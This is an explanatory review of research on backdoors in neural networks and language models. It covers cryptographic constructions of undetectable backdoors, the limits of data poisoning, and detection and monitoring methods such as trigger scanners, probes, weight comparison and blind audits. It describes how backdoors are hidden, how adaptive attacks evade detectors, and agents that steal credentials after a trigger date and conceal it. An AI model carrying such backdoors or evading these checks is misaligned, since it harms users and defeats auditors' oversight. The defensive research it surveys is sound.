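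The construction begins with a simple checksum. The trainer divides the numbers in the input into n groups and secretly assigns "odd" or "even" to each group. An extra circuit in the network checks whether the count of non-negative numbers in each group is odd or even, and overrides the network's output if every group matches its assignment. An input matches by accident with probability 2^(−n), which for n = 100 is about one in 10^30. But the trainer can make any input match by flipping the signs of at most n numbers.

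Anyone who reads the weights can find this pattern and use it. The full construction therefore replaces the checksum with a *digital signature*, which software companies use to show that an update is genuine. The signer uses a private key to sign a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the private key.

The trainer builds the checking procedure and the public key into the network, alongside the ordinary classifier. The network treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the network gives the answer the trainer encoded in the message. Otherwise it gives the ordinary classifier's answer.

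A tester who found an input on which the original and tampered models differ would have forged a valid signature, so finding such an input is infeasible if forging is. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Nobody has proved that they do, but most of modern cryptography depends on their existence.

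Part of this guarantee holds even against someone who has the weights. The weights contain only the public key, so that person can't produce a triggered input, even after seeing old ones. But *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes the signature-checking circuit itself as easy to discover by inspecting the weights. An auditor could therefore know that a model has a backdoor without being able to trigger it.

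Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a trainer can rebuild any network so that further training by gradient descent, the standard method, leaves it unchanged. Fine-tuning on clean data would then not remove the backdoor. But a customer who fine-tuned such a network would find that it had learned nothing, which ought to raise suspicion.

### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

Their white-box result covers a much narrower class of models, those trained with *random Fourier features*. These networks have a single hidden layer, in which each unit computes the cosine of a weighted sum of the inputs. The weights in that sum are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only how the units are combined into an answer.

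The dishonest trainer runs this method faithfully on the customer's data, but draws the "random" weights from a distribution with a secret direction built into it. Moving an input slightly along that direction shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore the combined answer.

Without the secret, the backdoored weights look like ordinary random numbers. Telling them apart from ordinary random numbers is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers use to design codes meant to resist quantum computers. If those problems are hard, no efficient auditor can detect the backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another kind of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

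However, the secret is easy to steal because the trainer adds the same change to every input. Anyone who sees an input with and without the change can subtract one from the other to find the change, then use the backdoor at will.

The definition also assumes that the auditor has only one model to judge, with no honest copy for comparison. If an honest copy exists, comparing the two sets of weights shows that they differ, however good the cryptography is. The proof of undetectability therefore matters most when the dishonest trainer made the only copy. A customer could demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the agreed method on the agreed data, but would also have to supply or certify the random numbers, because the attack changes only those. Goldwasser and colleagues add that this remedy suits a provider who only rents out computing power, and is much harder to apply to one who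 also brings the expertise.

### How close the proofs come to language models

Training changes all of a language model's many layers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that this matters for the white-box proof because the proof compares the tampered weights with a known random distribution, and nobody can write down the distribution of a pretrained model's weights.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* later extended the cryptographic approach to pretrained image classifiers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) covers deep networks and a stronger, statistical kind of white-box undetectability, which does not depend on limits to the auditor's computing time.

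Two constructions from 2024 apply to language models. The first uses *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The attacker converts the network into a logic circuit, inserts the backdoor, scrambles the circuit and converts it back into a network. This works for language models in theory, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* calls the scrambling step impractical. The second builds cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the standard design for language models. No efficient search can find the trigger, even with access to the weights, but *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* notes that this falls short of full white-box undetectability.

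None of these results gives an attacker a practical way to hide a backdoor in a language model from every efficient inspection of its weights, though an attacker may not need one. Someone who knows what to look for can easily find a signature-checking circuit in a small network, but auditors can't yet work out most of what the weights of a large language model do.

### Why the proofs don't cover poisoned data

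In all these constructions, the attacker controls the training or writes the weights, but someone who plants web pages can do neither. They can only add examples to the training data, and there is little reason to expect a network to learn to check signatures from examples, because each check requires an exact calculation over many bits.

A poisoned model differs slightly from a clean one even on ordinary inputs, as in Seddik and Seddik's formula for lost accuracy, whereas a model with a signature backdoor matches the original on every input a tester can find. Goldwasser and colleagues thought data poisoning could probably be detected by someone with white-box access to the model, because statistical methods can pick up the traces it leaves.

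Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that poisoning can't install a trigger rule that no efficient method can learn. A training run that installs a rule from labelled examples is itself a method of learning that rule. A defender with equally many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs could therefore run the same method and recover the rule.

Kaneko tested this on four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker fine-tuned each model to produce a fixed sentence when a list of 16 numbers, each between 0 and 1,023, satisfied a secret rule. The defender fine-tuned another copy of the same model to recognise such lists.

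The easy rule checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results, divided the sum by 1,024 and checked whether the remainder was at least 512.

| Secret rule | Attacker's model correct on new lists | Defender's model correct on new lists |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

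These figures are for 10,000 triggered examples, and guessing would give 50%. With the hard rule, the attacker's models were right on 82% to 87% of their own training lists, so they had memorised examples without learning anything that carried over to new ones.

The proof is of limited help to a defender because it assumes the defender already has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which may mean someone has already caught the attack. Kaneko acknowledges that obtaining these examples is a separate problem, and tested one solution, in which the defender used an existing search tool, Piccolo, to propose likely triggers. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear together. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed more, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

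The proof also requires the secret rule to enter training only through the labels, so it doesn't cover attacks that use correct labels and distorted photographs, like Turner and colleagues'. Kaneko's result means that ordinary label poisoning can't give a backdoor cryptographic protection. But a poisoned backdoor can get past the tests that a developer actually runs even without that protection.

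### When a trigger is just another feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, identify an obstacle that doesn't involve cryptography. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and kept the correct labels. The altered pictures were fairly realistic. Models trained on the altered collection were more likely to label a picture of something else "cat" if it contained a hat.

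They then found a similar rule that nobody had planted. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else could make a model trained on the original ImageNet answer "tennis ball". In both cases, an examiner who has only the dataset sees a feature that predicts a label.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every method of detecting backdoors must assume something about clean data or about attackers. They argue from examples and don't prove this for all datasets, but it is hard to see how a detector could work without such an assumption. Some defences assume that poisoned examples produce different activity inside the network than clean ones do. Others assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean data. An attacker who knows which assumption a defender relies on can design a backdoor that violates it.

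Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature is strong if adding a training example with it greatly changes the model's output on other examples with it. To estimate this effect, they trained 100,000 small networks for each experiment, each on a random subset of a standard collection of small images. They then removed the most suspicious tenth of the images, or a fifth in one case, and trained again.

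They tried eight poisoned versions of the collection. Beforehand, accuracy on triggered images was between 11% and 76%. Afterwards, it was within one percentage point of accuracy on clean images in every case, though clean accuracy fell by about 1.6 to 3.3 points.

In one experiment, the estimate initially failed because too many images were poisoned. The model learned the trigger so well from half of them that adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The researchers fixed this by training on smaller parts of the data. But they had found the problem by checking against a list of the poisoned images, which a defender would not have. Training 100,000 copies of a large language model is also infeasible.

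Khaddaj and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that a natural feature stronger than the planted one would make a better trigger, so there is no reason for a defence to flag the planted one first. That is reasonable for a developer who wants to remove whatever an attacker could exploit, but it doesn't help an investigator who wants to know whether anyone tampered with the data.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

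A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their starting point is a trick from the 1980s for using a faulty program safely. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers, with results wrapping around at some maximum as on a clock, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u and computes

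(x + u) + (y − u)

with three calls to P. The u cancels out. All three calls are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating the calculation with fresh values of u and taking the most common answer almost always gives the right sum. The user never learns which inputs P gets wrong.

A backdoored model is right on most ordinary inputs and wrong on some that an attacker picks. If the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input, the defender can replace a suspicious input with several random ones, each typical of ordinary data, and work out the answer from the model's answers to those. The attacker can't choose the random inputs, so the model will probably answer them correctly.

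This improves on an older defence that averages the model's answers over slightly noisy copies of the input. An attacker can defeat that defence by corrupting the answers on all inputs near a chosen one, with little effect on overall accuracy. The new method queries the model on inputs that may be far from the original.

The method needs no access to the weights and assumes nothing about the suspect model that the defender can't check. Its assumptions concern the task, whose correct answers must be close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a yes-or-no function dominated by a few simple patterns, such as a shallow decision tree. To be worth using, the method must also require fewer resources than training a clean model from scratch.

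These conditions probably exclude most of what language models do. The right reply to a request is not a simple function of its tokens, and there is no obvious way to split the request into random, unrelated requests whose replies add up to the right reply to the original. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real systems.

### Judging one input at a time

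Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender a narrower task. The defender doesn't have to decide whether a model has a backdoor, only whether the input now in front of it is a trigger. They describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original yes-or-no function f from a known class.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
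3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class that gives a different answer from f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with x*, and must tell which.

The trigger x* must be chosen at random after the attacker has fixed the original function f. Otherwise, the attacker could choose an f that already behaved oddly at x* and "insert" the backdoor by removing the oddity, leaving the defender nothing to notice. Real attackers choose their own triggers, but a poisoning method that works with almost any rare string comes close to meeting this condition.

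If the defender has unlimited computing time, whether defence is possible depends on the class's *VC dimension*, d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of yes and no answers. The best possible defender's probability of failure is roughly proportional to d × ε, up to 50%, the failure rate of random guessing. Reliable defence therefore requires ε to be much smaller than 1/d.

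The defender predicts the answer to the suspicious input from the function's answers to a random sample of other inputs, then compares the prediction with the actual answer. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable. The prediction can be wrong if the backdoor also changed inputs in the sample, so the defence works best against backdoors that change very few inputs. Random testing works best against backdoors that change many. If d were a billion, this defence would work only if the backdoor affected far fewer than one input in a billion, while three million random tests would probably miss a backdoor that affected fewer than about one in five million. Neither method would be reliable against backdoors between those two rates.

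Defenders have limited time, however. Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, then an efficient defence exists for that class. For some classes, defence is easier than learning. With decision trees and uniformly random inputs, for example, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once. But for the class of all logic circuits of reasonable size, they prove under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient defence exists.

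Neural networks can imitate any such circuit, so no efficient defence can work for every possible network. This leaves open whether one could work for the networks that ordinary training produces. Christiano and colleagues' attacker chooses the backdoored function directly, as a dishonest trainer could, and can therefore use obfuscation. Kaneko points out that an attacker who can only poison labels can't choose the function directly, because the poison can only install rules that training can learn.

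## How well detection methods find backdoors

Practical detectors look for traces that ordinary backdoors tend to leave, rather than trying to catch every possible backdoor. The traces a defender can look for depend on what they have access to: the training data, only the finished weights, a related model known to be clean, or the inputs and outputs of a model in use. In laboratory tests, the better detectors find most of the backdoors that researchers plant. They do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of backdoor, and some fail completely against an attacker who knows how they work.

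### Outliers in the training data

A defender who has the training data can look for the poisoned examples directly. An early method is *spectral signatures*, which Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry published in 2018 for image classifiers. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records its internal activity on all the training images with a given label. They then find the direction in which this activity varies most and remove the images that lie furthest out along it. After doing this for every label, they train a new network on the remaining images.

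The method assumes that poisoned images produce clearly different activity from clean ones, and that there are enough of them to matter. Suppose the activity on clean images has a variance of 1 in every direction. A fraction ε of the images with one label are poisoned, and their average activity lies a distance d from the clean average. The poison then adds

ε(1 − ε)d²

to the variance along the line between the two averages. If d is 10 and 5% of the images are poisoned, this comes to 4.75, so the poison stands out. At 0.1% it comes to only 0.1, which is easy to lose among the natural differences between images. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents were a far smaller share than that, and web text has no labels by which to sort it.

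### Working back from the weights

A defender who has only the finished model can try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, does this for image classifiers. The defender picks a label, such as "speed limit", and searches for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to nearly every picture. In a clean network the patch usually has to be large to outweigh everything else in the picture. If the network has a backdoor for that label, a patch about the size of the attacker's trigger may be enough. The defender repeats the search for every label and flags any label whose patch is unusually small.

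This works if the trigger is small and the defender can list every possible payload. A language model has far too many possible payloads to list. Its vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens, so there are about 33 trillion possible payloads of just three tokens. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, give the size of the vocabulary as the reason such methods scale badly to language models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *ConfGuard*, describe most existing defences as slow and ineffective on language models because they were designed for classifiers.

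*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports results from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest to recover planted triggers. Gradient-based searches reached a recall of about 0.16 on a language model, which the organisers considered comparable to sampling sentences at random.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft avoid searching the whole vocabulary by extracting likely triggers from the model. Their scanner needs only the model's files and doesn't train anything. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the training examples that created the backdoor.

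The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn. With no question to answer, the model makes up a conversation, often reproducing one from its training data. The scanner repeats this 510 times with different settings for how the model chooses its next word. In a test on 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the training examples that the outputs matched most often all contained the trigger. The copies also reproduced a wider range of poisoned examples than of clean ones.

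Next, the scanner searches these outputs for recurring text. It groups similar outputs and keeps short fragments that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It then joins overlapping fragments into longer strings and takes the strings from the largest group.

These strings may contain the trigger along with a lot of ordinary text. The scanner cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions, and measures three things:

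- **Attention.** When a language model processes a token, its attention weights set how much information it takes from each earlier token. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens took information mainly from each other, and the question's tokens took little from the trigger.
- **Randomness of the output.** A trigger narrows the range of likely answers. The usual measure is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits. If one of them has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits.
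- **Change in the answer.** The scanner checks how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes when the candidate is present.

The scanner ranks the candidates by a weighted sum of these measurements and runs a final test on the ten best with 24 other questions. If any of these candidates makes the model's answers to different questions much more alike, as a fixed payload would, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

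Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 41 models whose payload was a fixed sentence. The scanner found 36 of them, or 88%. On the other five, it either failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or ranked it below the ten best candidates. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still make no errors on 13 clean models about one time in twenty.

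They also ran two earlier scanners on many of the same models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the payload, and ICLScan tests how readily a model picks up a dummy backdoor described in its prompt.

| Backdoored models | Number | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
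| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models, so its counts must differ slightly from those listed. Both older scanners did worse than their designers reported, and ICLScan detected these models only when the researchers gave it the exact payload. The Microsoft scanner may also do worse when someone else chooses the test models.

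### Insecure code and imprecise triggers

The results were less clear for models whose payload was insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only six of these, and the scanner flagged five. In four of the five, it recovered much or all of the trigger. In the other, it found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. These backdoors are harder to detect because insecure code can be written in many ways, so the trigger reduces the randomness of the output less than it does when the payload is a fixed sentence.

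Microsoft writes that a useful detector should assume nothing about the trigger or the payload, but the scanner's final test uses a score that depends on the payload. To judge the code models, the researchers replaced the similarity score with a program that looks for known security flaws. Detecting a slant in favour of one politician would need another score, and the defender would first have to think of looking for that slant.

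The scanner can expose a backdoor by recovering only part of its trigger, because models learn triggers imprecisely. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could weaken the scanner's advantage, but they didn't test such an attack.

The results are also limited because all the models acquired the backdoor in fine-tuning. A model pretrained on data that included a few hundred poisoned documents, then given long post-training on clean data, might reproduce much less of the poisoned data.

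### When the trigger is a subject

The scanner also works only if the leaked examples share a string. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether a model leaks such examples when they have no string in common. Their model answered with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with *Harry Potter*. They sampled 512 texts from it without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered the backdoor.

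Haselhorst and colleagues did not test the full Microsoft scanner. They generated texts of at most 30 tokens and used one sampling setting, while the scanner uses 510. More varied sampling might have produced more leaks. But users can express an obsession in many different ways, so even a hundred leaked examples might not contain a recurring phrase for the scanner to find.

### Trying tokens one by one

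In *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models, the defender knows which payload to look for, such as a loss of refusals. The defender has the weights but no training data or clean copy of the model. When the payload is known, the simplest approach is to try many tokens and see which ones produce it.

The researchers inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Because the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, this shows that a defender would often recognise the trigger after trying it, which is easier than thinking of it. For a single-token trigger, a defender could try the whole vocabulary, but even this shorter list took about 3.6 million test prompts per model. For a two-token trigger, the same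 list would give 576 million ordered pairs to try.

Many tokens unrelated to the backdoor also produced the payload. On Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token made the poisoned model comply with 53% of harmful requests. On a 4-billion-parameter model backdoored to call harmful prompts safe, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. In another case, the real trigger ranked only 345th. The researchers suggest that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the cause is sabotage or poor safety training.

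Gradient-based searches, which build a trigger step by step without a list, never recovered the planted one. They kept arriving at general jailbreak strings.

The researchers removed most of the misleading tokens by using a measurement inside the model that estimates how strongly the input and the weights interact to produce a behaviour such as refusal. They divided the measurement's value with a candidate token by its value without it, and planted triggers usually gave a lower ratio than jailbreak tokens. However, they give the cut-off as 0.70 in their description of the method but use 0.80 in their results. The improvement would be more convincing if they repeated the test on new models with a cut-off chosen in advance.

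The researchers also recommend watching benchmark scores, because some backdoors shifted the score on a truthfulness test by up to 10 percentage points. Refusal backdoors lowered the score, and backdoors that made answers more negative raised it. But they measured these shifts against a matched clean model, which the defender in their scenario doesn't have.

Some backdoors in the benchmark were easier to trigger than the attacker intended. In one, the trigger was a set of phrases referring to one American politician, but the names of two other politicians also set it off up to 97% of the time. A defender who tried prominent names would probably notice something wrong even without finding the intended trigger.

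### Comparing a suspect with a clean relative

Some defenders do have a clean model that resembles the suspect. Haselhorst and colleagues use one to find the subjects on which the suspect works differently. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learns how the suspect normally works but has no chance to learn the hidden rule. The defender then runs both models on a broad set of new prompts and calculates, for each prompt x,

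s(x) = Σ ‖h_clean(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

where h is a model's internal activity at the end of the prompt and the sum runs over its layers. A large score means that something in the suspect was not learnable from ordinary prompts. Neither model has to write an answer.

The researchers tested eight backdoored models on 518 subjects with ten prompts each. On the *Harry Potter* model, prompts about the books scored about 6 standard deviations above the average subject, and prompts expressing an obsession with a fictional series scored about 3 above, though neither set off the backdoor. Another backdoor activated only when the user both claimed to work for the government and asked about policy. Subjects related to each condition stood out separately, which would give an auditor a good start on working out the combination.

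The method helps less when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related subjects. For two models with string triggers that switched off refusals, requests for help with violence and cyberattacks ranked near the top. An auditor could infer from this that someone had tampered with the refusals, but would learn nothing about the string.

Haselhorst and colleagues describe the method as needing no prior knowledge of the backdoor, but for their test they specified a few of the 518 subjects by hand because those subjects were close to a trigger. The method ranks subjects but doesn't determine whether a model has a backdoor, so some subject will come first even for a clean model. When they applied it to the ordinary released version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, politically sensitive Chinese topics came first. They say this doesn't establish whether the developer intended the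 difference.

The choice of clean model also affects how well triggered prompts stand out. For two backdoors in Qwen models, they stood out by 7 to 10 standard deviations when the clean model was also a Qwen model, but by only 3 to 4 when it was a Llama model. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Haselhorst and colleagues tried six versions of an adaptive attack on the *Harry Potter* backdoor, and each made the backdoor less reliable. Without the adaptive attack, the backdoor worked every time and the books ranked first among the 518 subjects. In one version the books fell to 31st and the backdoor worked 48% of the time, and in another they fell to 86th and it worked 13% of the time. They conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. That conclusion is a little generous to the method, since a backdoor that works half the time can still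 be dangerous in an agent.

### Reading a trigger from changed weights

Khilar compares the weights themselves and never runs the suspect. The method is for a fine-tuned model whose base model is available. The auditor subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tuned version from the suspect's, which leaves a table of differences, ΔW. If x is the base model's internal representation of a token, then

σ = ‖ΔW x‖

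measures how differently the two models respond to that token. A token that the suspect has learned to watch for should have a high σ.

On its own this ranking is nearly useless, because any fine-tuning changes a model's response to some tokens more than others. When Khilar ranked tokens for two unrelated clean models, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore calculates how many standard deviations each token's score is above that token's average in comparisons between clean models. This requires at least five clean fine-tuned models, plus the one used for the subtraction.

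The method's highest-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. When attackers made relatively simple attempts at evasion, it found 12 of 14 backdoors in one test and 10 of 12 in another. One kind of stronger adaptive attacker reduced its success to 0 of 16, and eight of those backdoors still worked every time. Another kind reduced its success from 2 of 2 to 0 of 2 without weakening the backdoor or lowering the model's ordinary accuracy.

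In every model from the second adaptive test, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, but it still ranked first in at least one part of the network, so some evidence remained in the weights. A method that reported ten candidates might have caught it, but Khilar has not measured how many false alarms a longer list would cause on clean models.

The high score is also only a by-product of the backdoor. After all the weights that the method examines were reset to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In another model, the method still identified the trigger after training on clean data had destroyed the backdoor.

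Khilar used a single synthetic task and counted no results from models above 0.5 billion parameters. Other evidence suggests that larger models may be a serious problem for weight-based detection. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector that separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. TrojAI, a research programme on detecting backdoors, also concluded that weight analysis works much less well on large models than on smaller ones.

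### Watching a model in use

A live monitor has an easier task in one respect, because it doesn't have to find the trigger in advance. An attacker will supply it, or a user will by accident. The monitor only has to detect that something is wrong before the payload does any damage.

In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained *probes* on the internal activity of the models from *Sleeper Agents*. A probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in that activity by a fixed weight and adds the results. Haselhorst and colleagues note that these probes could predict bad behaviour after training on generic pairs of contrasting examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues agree that the probes were accurate, but object that testing a model this way requires prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender won't normally have. That is a strong objection to using probes to scan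 a model before release, but it matters less for monitoring the model while people use it.

Later evidence gives some reason to doubt that generic probes would catch every backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, the direction of internal activity associated with a backdoor often didn't match the direction associated with the behaviour the backdoor produced. A probe that looks for a general sign of refusal, for example, could miss a backdoor that suppresses refusals in some other way. *ToxScreen* did not test Anthropic's probes, though. Khilar mentions an adaptive attack on monitors of internal activity that worked but made the model worse at writing database queries.

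A defender who has a clean model can compare its predictions with the suspect model's as text is generated. CleanGen checks whether the suspect model gives its next token a much higher probability than the clean model does, and if so, replaces it with the clean model's token. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) tested CleanGen and a defence that retrains the suspect model. Both weakened backdoors that made the model's opinions more biased, but with either a large loss of quality or a lot of extra computing.

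A monitor can inspect an agent's commands before they run. Pallakonda and colleagues built one for their SilentCall agents, which steal credentials after a certain date. A small classifier rates every command as safe, worrying or critical in about 4 milliseconds. A language model then reads the conversation around each critical command and decides whether the user's request justifies it.

On 10,007 commands, the classifier caught every theft but also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate commands. Adding the second stage reduced this to 1.73% and still caught every theft. At that rate, an agent that runs 1,000 legitimate commands a day would raise about 17 false alarms daily. Every theft in the test used the same command, which makes the 100% detection rate less impressive. Pallakonda and colleagues say that performance on other payloads is a separate question.

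They also detected the backdoor before use. When they increased the randomness of the output, the smaller agent attempted the theft on about 1.3% of ordinary requests that didn't contain the trigger. A defender who ran a few thousand harmless tasks would probably see it, although one variant of the agent attempted the theft only half as often. Another of their methods compared weights, but it required the defender to train a clean model with the suspect model's training recipe, which is realistic only for model hubs and large safety teams. Standard safety benchmarks didn't distinguish the poisoned agents from clean ones.

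### Blind audits

In most of these tests, the people who designed the detector also planted the backdoor. A blind audit is a better test of whether investigators can find something they don't already know about. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have the hidden objective of pleasing the systems that rate its answers, even by exploiting their known errors. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all uncovered the objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it.

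A backdoor should be harder to find than this hidden objective, which influenced the model's behaviour quite broadly and had no rare trigger. The teams also knew they were looking for something, unlike most people who download a model. Haselhorst and colleagues call this kind of auditing feasible but labour-intensive.

Lamerton and Roger's audits of secretly loyal models also support this, since they relied on questioning alone and mostly failed. There have been too few of these exercises to measure how much access helps, but the results from four human teams and a set of automated audits suggest that conversation alone is a poor way to search.

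*ToxScreen* cites work in which some tampered models disclosed the modification when auditors questioned them in the right way. Such a disclosure is a useful lead, but its absence is only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. SilentCall's agents, for example, learned not to mention their thefts merely because none of their training examples mentioned them.

### Why laboratory rates don't carry over

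In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) questioned whether detectors that score well on standard benchmarks would also find backdoors in practice. They planted backdoors in different ways and reran existing detectors. According to *ToxScreen*'s summary, detection depended heavily on how intensively the attacker had poisoned the model. A detection rate measured at only one poisoning intensity may therefore not hold at others.

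The test models are also much alike. The Microsoft study used 47 backdoored models. The researchers trained 45 of them, using two kinds of backdoor adapted from *Sleeper Agents*, and the other two were public copies of the fixed-sentence kind. The models tested are also smaller than frontier models. The largest in the Microsoft study had 14 billion parameters. *ToxScreen* goes up to 70 billion, but its list of candidate triggers already included the planted one.

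Researchers made all these test models, including the ones that Haselhorst and colleagues obtained from other groups. Nobody has a large collection of models that real attackers have tampered with, so we can't directly measure how often a detector would catch real tampering. A detector that finds 88% of laboratory backdoors could find a higher share of those made by a careless attacker and none of those made by a careful one.

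### What a positive result would mean

The rarity of real backdoors also affects how to interpret an alarm. Let p be the fraction of models that have a backdoor, s the fraction of backdoors that the detector catches, and f the fraction of clean models that it wrongly flags. The probability that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a hub hosts 100,000 models, ten of them backdoored. A detector that catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models would flag nine backdoored models and about 1,000 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 100 clean models, and about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

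To be 95% confident that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, its designers would have to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. Scanning only 13 without a false alarm wouldn't rule out a rate of 20%, which would mean about 20,000 false alarms on this hub.

A second detector can narrow the list. If it had the same 90% and 1% rates, and its errors were independent of the first one's, using it to scan the flagged models would leave about eight backdoored models and ten clean ones. The errors probably would not be independent, though, because a model with an unusual but harmless history, such as fine-tuning on very repetitive text, could easily trigger both detectors.

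The same detector is much more useful when investigators already have reason to suspect a backdoor. Suppose an investigator has 100 models from suppliers with a poor security record, and ten of them have backdoors. With a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector would flag nine backdoored models and on average about one clean one, so about 91% of its alarms would be correct. This assumes that it catches 90% of the backdoors these attackers actually use. Against an attacker like the ones who reduced Khilar's method to 0 of 16, the detection rate s would be close to zero, and a clean result would be almost no evidence that the model was safe.

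## Why gradual change in a model can hide tampering

Frequent updates make some tampering with AI models harder to detect. They rule out the simplest test, which is checking that a model's weights haven't changed, and they can let an attacker shift its general behaviour in steps too small to notice. But a backdoor with a rare trigger is hard to notice even without frequent updates, because it barely affects ordinary behaviour. A developer who updates often also has a series of old versions to compare, unlike someone who downloads a single finished model.

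### Retrained models, new versions and released weights

Whether updating helps an attacker depends on how the model changes. Some models keep learning from incoming data while people use them. A spam filter may retrain on messages that users marked as spam, and an intrusion detector may retrain on last week's network traffic. An outsider can influence such a model just by sending it data. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose behaviour users quickly changed in 2016 by talking to it.

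In most language-model products, by contrast, the weights stay fixed until the developer replaces the model with a new version. The new version may keep the same name, so users can't always tell that the model has changed. To affect the next version, an attacker has to tamper with the developer's training data or systems, and the developer has a chance to test the result before releasing it.

A model released for anyone to download doesn't change after release, so every copy should be identical. Anyone can check this with a *hash*, a short code computed from a file. If even one weight differs, the hash will almost certainly differ too. A matching hash shows that a copy is the same as the original, but the original may already have contained a backdoor. A model's behavior can also change while its weights stay the same. SilentCall's agents began stealing credentials when the date reached a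 chosen year.

When a developer retrains a model, a hash can still confirm that the version in use is the one that passed the tests. It can't help compare one version with the next, because ordinary training may change nearly every weight. If someone alters seven neurons in a model that should not have changed, comparing it with the original shows which ones, but the same alteration made alongside a month of retraining is one small difference among billions.

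### Drift and triggered backdoors
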